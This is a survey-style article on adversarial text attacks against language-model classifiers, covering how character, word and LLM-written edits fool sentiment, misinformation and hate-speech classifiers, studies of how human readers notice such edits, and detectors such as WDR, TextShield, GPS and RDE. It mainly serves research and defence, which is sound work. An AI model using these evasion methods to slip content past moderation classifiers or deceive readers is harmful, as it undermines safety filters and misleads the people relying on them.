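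Prompted models may be more vulnerable because their original predictions are less confident, so a small change to the text is enough to flip them. Formento and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Llama 3 classified 91% of SST-2 reviews correctly, and CEAttack succeeded on 20% of those. On news topics, its accuracy was only 62% and the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The two tasks differ in other ways, such as text length, so this evidence is only suggestive. Qwen2.5-1.5B is also a small model, and a larger one might depend less on fine-tuning.

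Larger models aren't always more robust. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* tested character and word edits on four tasks related to misinformation, such as fact checking and spotting propaganda. Attacks on Google's Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT, a smaller model.

Other results seem to favour newer models but are hard to interpret. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models for the Portuguese Language* (Figueiredo, Moura and Alvim, 2025) reports an attack success rate of about 93% for sentiment analysis on BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, and a 6.6% drop in performance for Sabiá, a Portuguese large language model. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them greatly exaggerates any difference in robustness.

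*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler and BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa or Google's language model Flan-T5. But BERT-Attack fooled RoBERTa 80% of the time in the Vitorino study, and the BERT classifier in the 2025 paper was only 48% accurate before any attack. The zero success rates may therefore reflect the experimental setup more than the models.

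### Typos in the training data

Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of ordinary writing, which includes many typing mistakes. They might therefore recognise "beuatiful", even though their tokenizers also break it into unfamiliar pieces.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in up to 12 languages. Their program imitates human typing errors. For example, it replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. The task closest to sentiment classification was inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Bad Characters* used the same three-label task. With one typo for every ten words, Qwen3's accuracy on inference hardly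 changed, while accuracy on mathematical problems fell more.

Zhao and colleagues also found that human-like typos often did less harm than random ones, possibly because the models' training data contained similar mistakes. The evidence for this difference is stronger in mathematics than in classification. With seven typos for every ten words, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% on mathematical problems when the typos were human-like and 12.0% when they were random. On natural language inference, the scores were 43.2% and 40.7%, where guessing would give about 33%. With one typo for every ten words, human-like typos harmed inference at least as much as random ones.

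Larger Gemma models lost less of their performance than smaller ones, but Qwen3 showed no steady improvement with size. Neither training models to follow instructions nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made them more robust to typos.

These typos were random, and the DeepWordBug experiments showed that choosing typos to fool the model makes a great difference. Charmer, which searches for damaging character changes, fooled the 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 7B on nearly all SST-2 reviews. Newer models may do better against such attacks, but tests with random typos can't show whether they do.

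### Edits written by a language model

A language model can write the edits, so an attacker no longer needs a list of synonyms or a program for each kind of edit. *FLEX* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, used GPT-3.5 to write character-, word- and sentence-level edits. One instruction was to insert, delete or change a random character, another was to replace the most significant word with a similar one, and others were to rewrite the sentence.

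A language model can write a fluent edit more easily than it can find one that fools the classifier. In Self-Fool, the model tries up to 20 times to replace words with synonyms that keep the meaning, but it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. On SST-2 with Llama 3, its successful edits raised perplexity only from 74 to 83, much less than CEAttack's did, but the attack succeeded about a ninth as often as CEAttack.

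*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) presents TREPAT, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase the text and queries the victim classifier to search for a version that changes its decision. One aim is to use fewer queries, since replacing words one at a time can take several thousand for a single adversarial example.

Published success rates for rewriting attacks vary widely. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 15.7% for a rephrasing attack on a BERT misinformation classifier and 90.7% for an attack on HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language. The tasks and prompts differed, and some rewritten insults may no longer be insults, in which case the classifier was right to change its label. Both attacks targeted BERT models, so neither rate shows how well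 a large language model resists paraphrases.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) comes closer to comparing all three levels. It used a language model to grade students' answers and then altered the answers with an automatic editing program. Synonyms lowered grading quality most, typos lowered it somewhat, and paraphrases had almost no effect or improved it slightly. But some synonyms changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, so a lower grade wasn't always a mistake. The program also didn't search for edits that would fool the grader, so paraphrases that keep the meaning may be harmless on average and still include a few that an attacker could exploit.

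Defenders can use rewriting as well. Chai and colleagues have a language model reword each incoming text several times and then average the classifier's scores for all the versions:

average score = [F(x) + F(x₁) + … + F(xₘ)] ÷ (m + 1),

where x is the incoming text, x₁ to xₘ are the rewordings, and F is the probability that the text is harmful. If the attacker's text depends on one odd word or typo, most rewordings will probably lose it. The same method could work for reviews, with F as the probability of "positive". It couldn't undo an edit such as "soared" for "plummeted", however, because faithful rewordings would repeat the reversed meaning. It would also require extra work from a language model for every honest review.

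## What readers notice: a study with 378 participants

Some attacks only have to get past a classifier, but a fake review or phishing email also has to convince its reader. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, looked at 15 papers that introduced attacks and found that three had no human evaluation and eight relied on two to six people. They also surveyed 378 adults about nine word-level attacks.

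### The questionnaire

BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE take their new words from a language model. FGA, IGA and PSO use genetic algorithms or similar searches (FGA is a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack). TextFooler, PWWS and a 2018 attack by Kuleshov and colleagues use greedy search. The attacks targeted DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews. They produced 25,283 successful examples, and the questionnaire drew on about 3,000 of them, none longer than 50 words.

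The questionnaire began by describing computer-altered text as text in which a program had replaced some words with others. It then had three parts:

1. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative, and judged its grammar, the clarity of its meaning, and whether it was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words that seemed to have changed.
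2. They read four more altered texts. This time the questionnaire gave the number of changed words, and participants had to mark exactly that many.
3. They compared these four texts with the originals and judged whether the attack had added grammar errors and whether it had kept the meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found 178 of the participants through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The other 200 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They received £3 each and had to pass two attention checks. Across both groups, 136 participants were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

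### Labels and suspicion

Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Correct label | Suspicion rate | Localisation rate, number of changes unknown | Localisation rate, number known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
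| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |

For the last four attacks, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from that for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, the share was barely better than guessing, yet readers suspected these two less often than most of the others. These results would make sense if their fluent substitutes often reverse the meaning.

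An attacker who wants to fool both the classifier and the reader needs a text that keeps its label and passes as human writing. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many of the altered texts did both. If the two were independent, about 29% would have (71.86% × 39.67%).

The choice of texts probably made the attacks look more suspicious than they usually are. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the altered texts by the share of words changed, in five-point steps up to 40%, and sampled evenly from the groups as far as they could. By their count, about 63% of the judgements in the first part concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. For TextFooler the share was 78%, although in its original test it changed only 6% to 17% of the words on average. Suspicion rose with the number of words changed, so readers would probably suspect fewer of the texts these attacks normally produce.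 FGA's low suspicion rate may also be partly due to its 20% limit on changed words, although IGA has the same limit and aroused more suspicion.

### The reader as a detector

Measured as a detection program would be, these readers had a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 21%. Their accuracy on an even mix of altered and unaltered texts was 69.5%, almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler's edits alone.

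A detector that raised as many false alarms as these readers would be hard to use. Half the texts in the questionnaire were altered, so about 74% of the texts that readers flagged had been altered. If only one text in a hundred were altered, that share would fall below 3%. FGWS, the word-frequency detector, caught about the same share of PWWS's edits on SST-2 as readers did here, with about half the false-positive rate.

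The instructions probably raised the rates at which participants suspected both altered and unaltered texts. Participants knew from the start that a program might have replaced some of the words, and they had to answer the same question about every text. Somebody choosing a restaurant has no such warning and may blame an odd word on a careless or eccentric reviewer. The warning could also explain why participants suspected one in five unaltered texts, many of which were informal and some badly written. The 39-point gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues had no group of readers without the warning, so their data don't show how large its effect was.

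Readers who have been warned can still miss most changes. The students in Liang and colleagues' 2017 test were also looking for modified passages, and they found only 2% of the changes.

### Finding the altered words

When participants suspected a text but didn't know how many words had changed, they correctly marked 45.28% of the altered words. When they knew the number, they marked 52.38%. (Dyrmishi and colleagues call this measure "detectability".)

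The second figure is less impressive given how many altered words the texts contained. Judging by the groups the texts came from, about 23% of the words in an average text had been changed, so marking words at random would have found about 23% of the changes. Participants also had to mark exactly as many words as the attack had changed, so for every altered word they missed, they marked an unaltered one, and nearly half of their choices were wrong.

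The first figure excludes every altered text that a participant accepted as human writing. Including those texts would lower the localisation rate to roughly 27% (60.33% × 45.28%), which is closer to what a reader would achieve without hints about a particular text.

### Why a text looks suspicious

Suspicion depended strongly on whether the text made sense. Participants rated the clarity of each text from 1 ("not clear") to 4 ("very clear"):

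| Clarity of the altered text | Share that readers suspected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 75.7% |
| 3 | 56.7% |
| 4 | 25.5% |

When the meaning of an altered text was very clear, readers suspected it only slightly more often than they suspected unaltered texts (21.43%). But the attacks seldom left the meaning that clear. Altered texts had an average clarity rating of 2.60, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

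Bad grammar seems to have made readers suspicious, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that it didn't. The question in the published questionnaire was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "no" means that the text has errors. Readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts for which they answered "no" and 44.6% of those for which they answered "yes". Dyrmishi and colleagues seem to have read "yes" as "yes, there are errors", which would explain why they found that participants reported errors more often in texts that they took for human writing.

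The same mix-up would explain two other oddities in the paper. It reports grammar errors most often in CLARE's texts (53.8%) and least often in BERT-Attack's (23.7%), yet when participants compared altered texts with the originals, they said CLARE had added errors least often (16.4%) and BERT-Attack most often (55.4%). The paper also reports that readers found fewer errors as more words changed, whereas LanguageTool, the proofreading program, found more. If the first set of figures is actually the share of texts with good grammar, both oddities disappear, and texts with worse grammar also tend to arouse more suspicion, as one would expect.

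The answers from the third part don't have this problem, because the question was directly about added errors. Participants found them in 40.6% of the altered texts. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%, so an attack that passes a grammar checker may still look ungrammatical to a person.

Changing more words made texts seem more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on the share of correct labels or the localisation rate.

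Language proficiency made less difference than one might expect. Native speakers labelled 70.7% of the altered texts correctly, and people with limited proficiency 72.4%. People with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy, but they don't give false-alarm rates for each group, so that group may have suspected unaltered texts more often too.

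### Are typos easy to spot?

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks, saying that people can easily detect them. They support this with research on automatic spelling correction and cite no study of readers. In slides about the study, their example of a character-level attack turns "An imaginative comedy/thriller" into "Ann imagunatove comedy/Thrillir". Anyone would notice that, but the strongest character attacks change only one or two characters in a review, and some attacks in the *Bad Characters* study use characters that readers can't see.

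*TextBugger* had already surveyed readers about edits that were mostly misspellings, split words and look-alike characters. In that survey, 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read original and attacked film reviews and online comments, labelled each text and marked any suspicious words or inappropriate expressions. They gave the correct label to 94.9% of the attacked texts and 95.5% of the originals. They found 30.1% of the errors the attack added and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts.

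The readers overlooked more than two thirds of the edits, even though they were looking for mistakes. Many of the texts were longer than those in the 2023 study, which makes a single typo easier to miss. Some edits were much more visible than others. Readers found inserted spaces most easily, followed by substituted characters. Among the substitutions, they mostly noticed a zero in place of an "o" and seldom a "1" in place of an "l". Synonyms were the hardest to find, which supports one part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' assumption, that typos are easier to spot than replaced words.

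The survey didn't ask whether a computer had altered the text, so it measures how well readers locate changes, not how suspicious they find the text. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) compare how suspicious two attacks look on a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A typo attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which they expect to arouse little suspicion. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which has no misspelling but hardly sounds like something a person would write. They therefore asked people to rate suspiciousness on a scale instead of answering yes or no, and used the ratings to train a program that an attacker could use to choose less suspicious edits.

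One study, *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), directly compared edits of different sizes, though in research papers rather than reviews. It tested attacks on language models that assess scientific papers, and 31 master's and PhD students looked for the edits. In the first task, students saw an altered paper and a clean one and had to pick the altered one. In the second, they knew which kind of attack a paper contained and had to find the altered paragraph.

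| Attack | Type of edit | Picked the altered paper | Found the altered paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 62% (8 of 13) | 96% (24 of 25) |
| PuncAttack | Added punctuation marks | 88% (15 of 17) | 69% (18 of 26) |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 63% (10 of 16) | 26% (7 of 27) |
| BERT-Attack | Words from a language model | 50% (4 of 8) | 8% (2 of 26) |
| StyleAdv | Sentences rewritten in another style | 73% (16 of 22) | 21% (4 of 19) |

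Lin and colleagues give only percentages. The counts in brackets are the ones that fit if 29 students answered for each attack. The percentages leave out students who said they couldn't tell, which in the first task was 16 of 29 for DeepWordBug and 21 of 29 for BERT-Attack.

Students were no more likely to identify the altered paper when it contained misspellings than when it contained synonyms. But once they knew that a paper contained misspellings, nearly all of them found the right paragraph, compared with only about a quarter for synonyms. The assumption in the 2023 study therefore seems right for readers who are checking the spelling but doubtful for others. The samples are tiny, and a typo is easier to overlook in a whole paper than in a 20-word review.

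Despite its low figures, BERT-Attack could reverse a sentence's meaning. In Lin and colleagues' example, it changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads well but means the opposite.

The type of misspelling matters too. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024) tested character substitutions in several Indian languages on three native speakers per language. The speakers rated random substitutions much lower for grammar and similarity than substitutions based on a letter's sound or shape. But they heard recordings of the sound-based edits, so those ratings don't show how noticeable the spelling was.

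A conspicuous edit can still leave the opinion clear to readers. *VertAttack* (2024) describes an attack that writes words vertically. Crowdworkers who were not told to read downwards correctly labelled 77% of 100 altered Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with 81% of the originals. The classifiers' accuracy on altered text was only 7% to 26%.

### Can people choose better words?

Readers often notice the words a program substitutes, but a person might choose less noticeable ones. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by having 43 crowdworkers attack a RoBERTa classifier.

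The workers edited 170 IMDB reviews in a web page that highlighted the words with the most influence on the prediction. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they saw the classifier's new confidence after each change. They fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could choose any replacements, and 49% of the time when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in the field did even worse.

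Four algorithms then attacked the same 170 reviews, and new groups of readers rated the results for sentiment and naturalness, each from 1 to 5. In the table, every column of figures except the first covers only successful attacks. The last two columns are further limited to attacks that preserved the review's sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment preserved | Loss of naturalness (points) | Average queries |
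|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic (FGA) | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People were the worst at preserving the sentiment, although they were told to. When their attacks failed, 90% of the edited reviews kept their sentiment, so it seems they often fooled the classifier by changing the opinion in the review. Their successful edits were not significantly more or less natural than those of any algorithm.

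Participants did need far fewer queries, but that count leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting. They were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes to complete the task of four reviews.

One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", PSO with "deepest" and BAE with "liest", which isn't a word. All four versions fooled the classifier, but readers still rated each one as clearly negative, presumably because of the rest of the review.

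Length may also explain why BAE did much better here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where readers gave the correct label to only 55.4% of its texts. Those texts had at most 50 words, whereas IMDB reviewers usually repeat their opinion several times in a full review, so one reversed adjective has less effect on the overall sentiment. BAE's successful edits changed only 4% of the words in these reviews. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues also left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral, which would have removed some of the doubtful cases.

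They conclude that replacing single words may be too restrictive even for people, and suggest letting them rephrase whole passages instead.

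## What detection programs flag: TextShield and GPS

Unlike the readers whom Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed, a program can test how the victim classifier responds to a text. FGWS and RTD-Guard do this after picking out words that are rare or look as if a machine filled them in, but an attacker can avoid such words. An edit's effect on the prediction is harder to hide, because the attack is meant to change the prediction. Several detectors therefore measure how strongly the classifier depends on each word.

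### Removing one word at a time: WDR

Mosca and colleagues call their measure the word-level differential reaction, or WDR. Their detector replaces each word in turn with an "unknown word" marker and computes

WDR(w) = f_y(x without w) − max f_z(x without w), over all labels z other than y,

where x is the incoming text, y is the label that the classifier predicts for it, and f is the classifier's raw score for a label before it converts the scores into probabilities. A negative value means that the prediction changes when the word is missing.

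In one example, a negative IMDB review began "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and went on to mention "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the prediction became positive. The table gives the WDR for four words in each version:

| Word in the original | WDR | Word in the attacked version | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
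| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | realized | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restored the negative label. Removing "worst" from the original review halved the classifier's margin but didn't change the label, because the rest of the review was just as hostile.

The detector sorts a text's WDR values and passes them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 original IMDB reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had attacked. On IMDB, it reached an F1 of 0.94 against TextFooler and 0.88 against BAE, though it had trained on neither attack. On Rotten Tomatoes, its F1 against BAE was only 0.69. The sentiment of an unaltered 20-word review may also depend on one word, so a large WDR value for that word is weaker evidence of an attack.

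### TextShield: four measures of a word's influence

WDR needs one query for every word. TextShield uses gradients instead, which give the influence of all the words at once but require access to the classifier's internals. Its basic measure, called saliency, is

r(w) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂w,

where F_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label and w stands for the word's vector. A large value means that a small change to the vector would change the confidence a lot.

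A plain gradient can be misleading. If the classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient may be close to zero even for a word that matters. TextShield therefore calculates influence in four ways:

- The vanilla gradient is the formula above.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients, which support the prediction.
- Layerwise relevance propagation compares the text with a neutral input, such as one whose word vectors are all zero.
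- Integrated gradients start from a zero vector, move in a straight line to the word's real vector, and add up the gradients along the way.

Each of the four methods produces one value per token, and a small LSTM learns to classify the resulting sequence as adversarial or clean. A final layer combines the four results. The detector covers only the first 128 tokens of a text, so it could miss edits in the second half of an average IMDB review.

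*TextShield* justifies this design with a short derivation. A gradient-based attack shifts each word's vector in proportion to its gradient, so the words with the largest saliency change the most. But the derivation applies to the words in the original review, while the detector receives their replacements. It gives a reason to try saliency, but the evidence that the detector works comes from the test results.

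When TextShield flags a text, it tries to repair it by replacing the most influential words with their most common synonyms, then classifies the text again. Under the PWWS attack on IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy from 40.7% to 88.6%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%, probably in part because TextShield flagged some of them by mistake and replaced words in them.

### GPS: how far the text's vector moves

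Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, a paper accepted for the AAAI conference in 2026, measure changes inside the classifier and not in its output. GPS works as follows:

1. It averages the vectors that the classifier's last layer produces for the tokens, which gives one vector for the whole text.
2. It ranks the words by the size of their gradients.
3. It hides each of the 20 highest-ranked words behind a mask, one at a time, and computes the text's vector again.
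4. It measures how far the vector has moved.
5. It passes the distances and the importance scores, in the original word order, to a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sequence in both directions. The BiLSTM decides whether the text is adversarial.

The distance in step 4, which Tuck and Verma call sensitivity, is

s_k = 1 − (e · e_k) ÷ (‖e‖ ‖e_k‖),

where e is the vector for the full text and e_k is the vector with word k hidden. The fraction is the cosine similarity, so a word that makes no difference has a sensitivity of 0.

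Tuck and Verma illustrate this with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible":

| Hidden word | Cosine similarity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| film (attacked version) | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| severely (attacked version) | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| terrible (attacked version) | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| awful (original) | 0.986 | 0.014 |

Hiding the substitute moves the vector twice as far as hiding the original word. The figures for "awful" and "terrible" match the paper's averages for unaltered and attacked texts, so the example may be only an illustration.

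On average, sensitivity was 1.93 times as high in attacked texts as in unattacked ones when GPS chose words by gradient, and 1.88 times as high when it chose them at random. An attack therefore seems to make the vector of the whole text less stable, rather than affecting only the words it changed. Choosing words by gradient still helps the BiLSTM. On IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool RoBERTa, GPS was 91.9% accurate with the gradient ranking and 84.6% with random words.

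GPS doesn't need to hide many words. With only five, it kept more than 98% of the F1 it achieved with 50.

### Detectors that examine the text as a whole

Like GPS, Yoo and colleagues' detector, robust density estimation (RDE), uses the vector that the classifier computes for a text. RDE checks whether this vector lies among those of ordinary reviews and, unlike GPS, hides no words.

The classifier tends to place reviews with the same label near one another. RDE fits a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the training reviews of each label. The density at the vector z of an incoming review is proportional to

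exp( −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

where μ is the centre of the cluster for the predicted label and Σ describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. RDE flags a review if its density is low. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, too many to estimate Σ reliably, so RDE first reduces them to 100 and leaves out the training reviews that lie furthest from the rest.

RDE needs no attack examples for training. With the false-positive rate fixed at 10% and BERT as the victim classifier, it caught 96.6% of TextFooler's edits and 93.8% of BAE's on IMDB. On the short reviews in SST-2, it caught only 66.1% of TextFooler's and 48.0% of BAE's.

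A detector published by Zheng and colleagues in 2023 measures the sharpness of the loss. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so they tend to produce texts that are only just on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels. *GradID* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, describes such inputs as lying in steep, narrow regions of the loss. The detector searches for the small shift δ in the text's vectors that raises the loss most:

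sharpness = max [ loss(x + δ) − loss(x) ], over all shifts δ up to a set size.

It flags the text if the result exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Are misspellings easier or harder to detect?

The published scores disagree about which size of edit is hardest to catch. These are TextShield's F1 scores on IMDB, with BERT as the victim classifier:

| Source of the edited texts | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
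| TextFooler | Word | 0.966 |
| PWWS | Word | 0.927 |
| Visual | Character | 0.849 |
| T3 | Sentence | 0.814 |
| PAWS | Sentence | 0.803 |

*TextShield* concludes that character edits are harder to detect than word edits, and sentence edits harder still. WDR and FGWS follow the same pattern in its tests, with lower scores throughout. But Tuck and Verma found almost the opposite for GPS. Their table gives accuracy on IMDB, with RoBERTa as the victim classifier:

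| Attack | Type | GPS | Sharpness | TextShield (their version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Word | 84.5% | 87.3% | 78.3% |
| TextFooler | Word | 91.9% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 95.8% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

GPS is most accurate on misspellings, while the sharpness detector is least accurate on them. The sharpness detector's gap between DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack is only 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 texts, but GPS's 11-point gap is far too large to be chance. Tuck and Verma tried six combinations of dataset and classifier. GPS did best on DeepWordBug in all six, and the sharpness detector did worst on it in four.

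Tuck and Verma wrote their own version of TextShield because the official code was unavailable. On IMDB, DeepWordBug was harder for it to detect than TextFooler, as in the original paper. On Yelp, with the same classifier, it was 87.4% accurate on DeepWordBug and 84.9% on TextFooler. Which attack is harder to detect can therefore depend on the reviews, even when the detector is the same.

RDE's results are closer to TextShield's. Yoo and colleagues tested it on the misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues and measured an AUC of 91.0% on IMDB with BERT, compared with 97.7% for TextFooler. Perplexity was barely better than guessing against these misspellings, with an AUC of 55.0% compared with 50% for chance.

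#### Two very different character attacks

"Visual" refers to VIPER, a program by Eger and colleagues. It picks characters at random and may alter words anywhere in a review, whereas DeepWordBug targets the most important words.

TextShield and WDR both rely on a few words having too much influence. VIPER may leave no such words, because when half the words in a review are unreadable to the classifier, removing any one of them changes little. This probably explains part of TextShield's low score on Visual. It can't fully explain why character edits are harder for TextShield to detect, since Tuck and Verma's version also did worse against DeepWordBug than against TextFooler on IMDB.

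#### What each detector trained on

The detectors were also trained differently. In its main tests, TextShield was not trained on the attack it was tested on. If that was also true of the test on Visual, it had been trained only on word substitutions. GPS was trained and tested on the same attack, which would normally give it an advantage.

Tuck and Verma's transfer tests allow a check on this explanation. They trained each detector on one attack and tested it on another, using IMDB and Yelp together. The table gives F1:

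| Trained on | GPS on DeepWordBug | GPS on TextFooler | GPS on BERT-Attack | TextShield on DeepWordBug | TextShield on TextFooler | TextShield on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.729 |
| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.841 | 0.794 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.855 | 0.807 |

Even when GPS was trained only on TextFooler's synonyms, it scored slightly higher on misspellings (0.915) than on synonyms (0.904), so training on misspellings is not the main reason it detects them well. Training mattered a little more for TextShield. Its F1 on DeepWordBug was 0.831 after training on that attack and 0.799 after training on TextFooler. That three-point difference is smaller than the gap of almost twelve points between TextFooler and Visual in the original paper.

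The sharpness detector uses a threshold and doesn't train on a particular attack. In the same test, its F1 was 0.84 on DeepWordBug, 0.83 on TextFooler and 0.84 on BERT-Attack, so its apparent weakness on misspellings disappears when the two sets of reviews are combined.

#### Why GPS may react to misspellings

Another explanation is that GPS may react strongly to a misspelled word because of how it computes its scores, even if the word had little effect on the prediction. A misspelled word usually breaks into several tokens. GPS ranks words by adding up the gradients of their tokens, so a word in four pieces tends to rank higher than a word in one. The text's vector is an average over tokens, so replacing four pieces with a mask also changes the average more than replacing one.

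Tuck and Verma did not test this, but two of their results fit it. Against DeepWordBug on IMDB, GPS was 93.6% accurate when it chose words at random, only about two points below its accuracy with the gradient ranking. They also measured the correlation between how well each ranking method picked out the altered words and how accurate the resulting detector was. It was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, so finding the altered words apparently made no difference against misspellings.

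If this explanation is right, GPS partly detects bad spelling, and it might raise more false alarms on reviews by careless typists. Neither paper includes a fair test of this, which would compare DeepWordBug's output with reviews that contain just as many ordinary typing errors.

#### Is PAWS an attack?

TextShield's low scores on sentence-level edits also need careful interpretation. PAWS ("Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling") is a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether programs can recognise a paraphrase. Many pairs contain nearly the same words in a different order. Its creators did not design it to change the label of a film review, and *TextShield* does not explain how it produced PAWS examples from IMDB.

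TextShield, WDR and GPS all depend on the classifier's reaction to a successful attack. They may not flag a reworded review that the classifier still labels correctly, and arguably they shouldn't. Yoo and colleagues saw this effect when they added failed attacks to their test. RDE's AUC dropped sharply for BAE and the adjusted TextFooler, which fail often, but hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which almost always succeed. Some of the texts from failed attacks were nearly identical to the originals.

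T3 is a true attack on classifiers, so its results are better evidence that sentence-level edits are hard to detect. TextShield's F1 against T3 ranged from 0.769 on news stories to 0.814 on IMDB. These results cover only one attack and one group of detectors, and GPS has no sentence-level results for comparison.

#### Phrases remain untested

Neither paper tests a phrase-level attack. The sentence-level scores are a poor substitute, because a phrase edit such as PLAT's leaves most of the review unchanged.

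The design of GPS suggests that it may have difficulty detecting multi-word insertions, because it hides one word at a time. If an attack has inserted "also somewhat" before a verb, hiding "somewhat" leaves "also" in place, which may be enough to preserve the wrong prediction and much of the effect on the text's vector. However, the BiLSTM receives the scores in order and could learn to recognise several suspicious words in a row.

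PLAT's phrases fit their context, as BERT-Attack's words do. On both IMDB and Yelp, GPS detected BERT-Attack less well than the other two attacks, so it may also detect PLAT less well, though only an experiment could settle this.

### Facing an unfamiliar attack

The lowest F1 in the transfer table is 0.649, for GPS trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack's fluent word substitutions. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, a program that flagged everything would have a higher F1 of 0.667, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

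Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks, and argue that detectors transfer badly from weak attacks to strong ones. But they judge an attack's strength by how easy it is to detect, so this explanation nearly restates the result. A more specific possibility is that the BiLSTM learns to rely on the large movements that broken-up words cause and BERT-Attack's ordinary words don't.

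Transfer from BERT-Attack to DeepWordBug works much better. GPS trained on BERT-Attack had an F1 of 0.862 on DeepWordBug, slightly above its score on BERT-Attack itself. A defender who can generate only one kind of training example should therefore use word substitutions chosen in context. Misspellings would be quicker to produce but would not train the detector to catch fluent edits.

GPS also worked fairly well on reviews from a different dataset. When trained on Yelp, it had an F1 of 0.883 on Yelp and 0.878 on IMDB. The sharpness detector's F1 fell from 0.913 to 0.755 in the same test, because a threshold that suits one set of reviews may not suit another.

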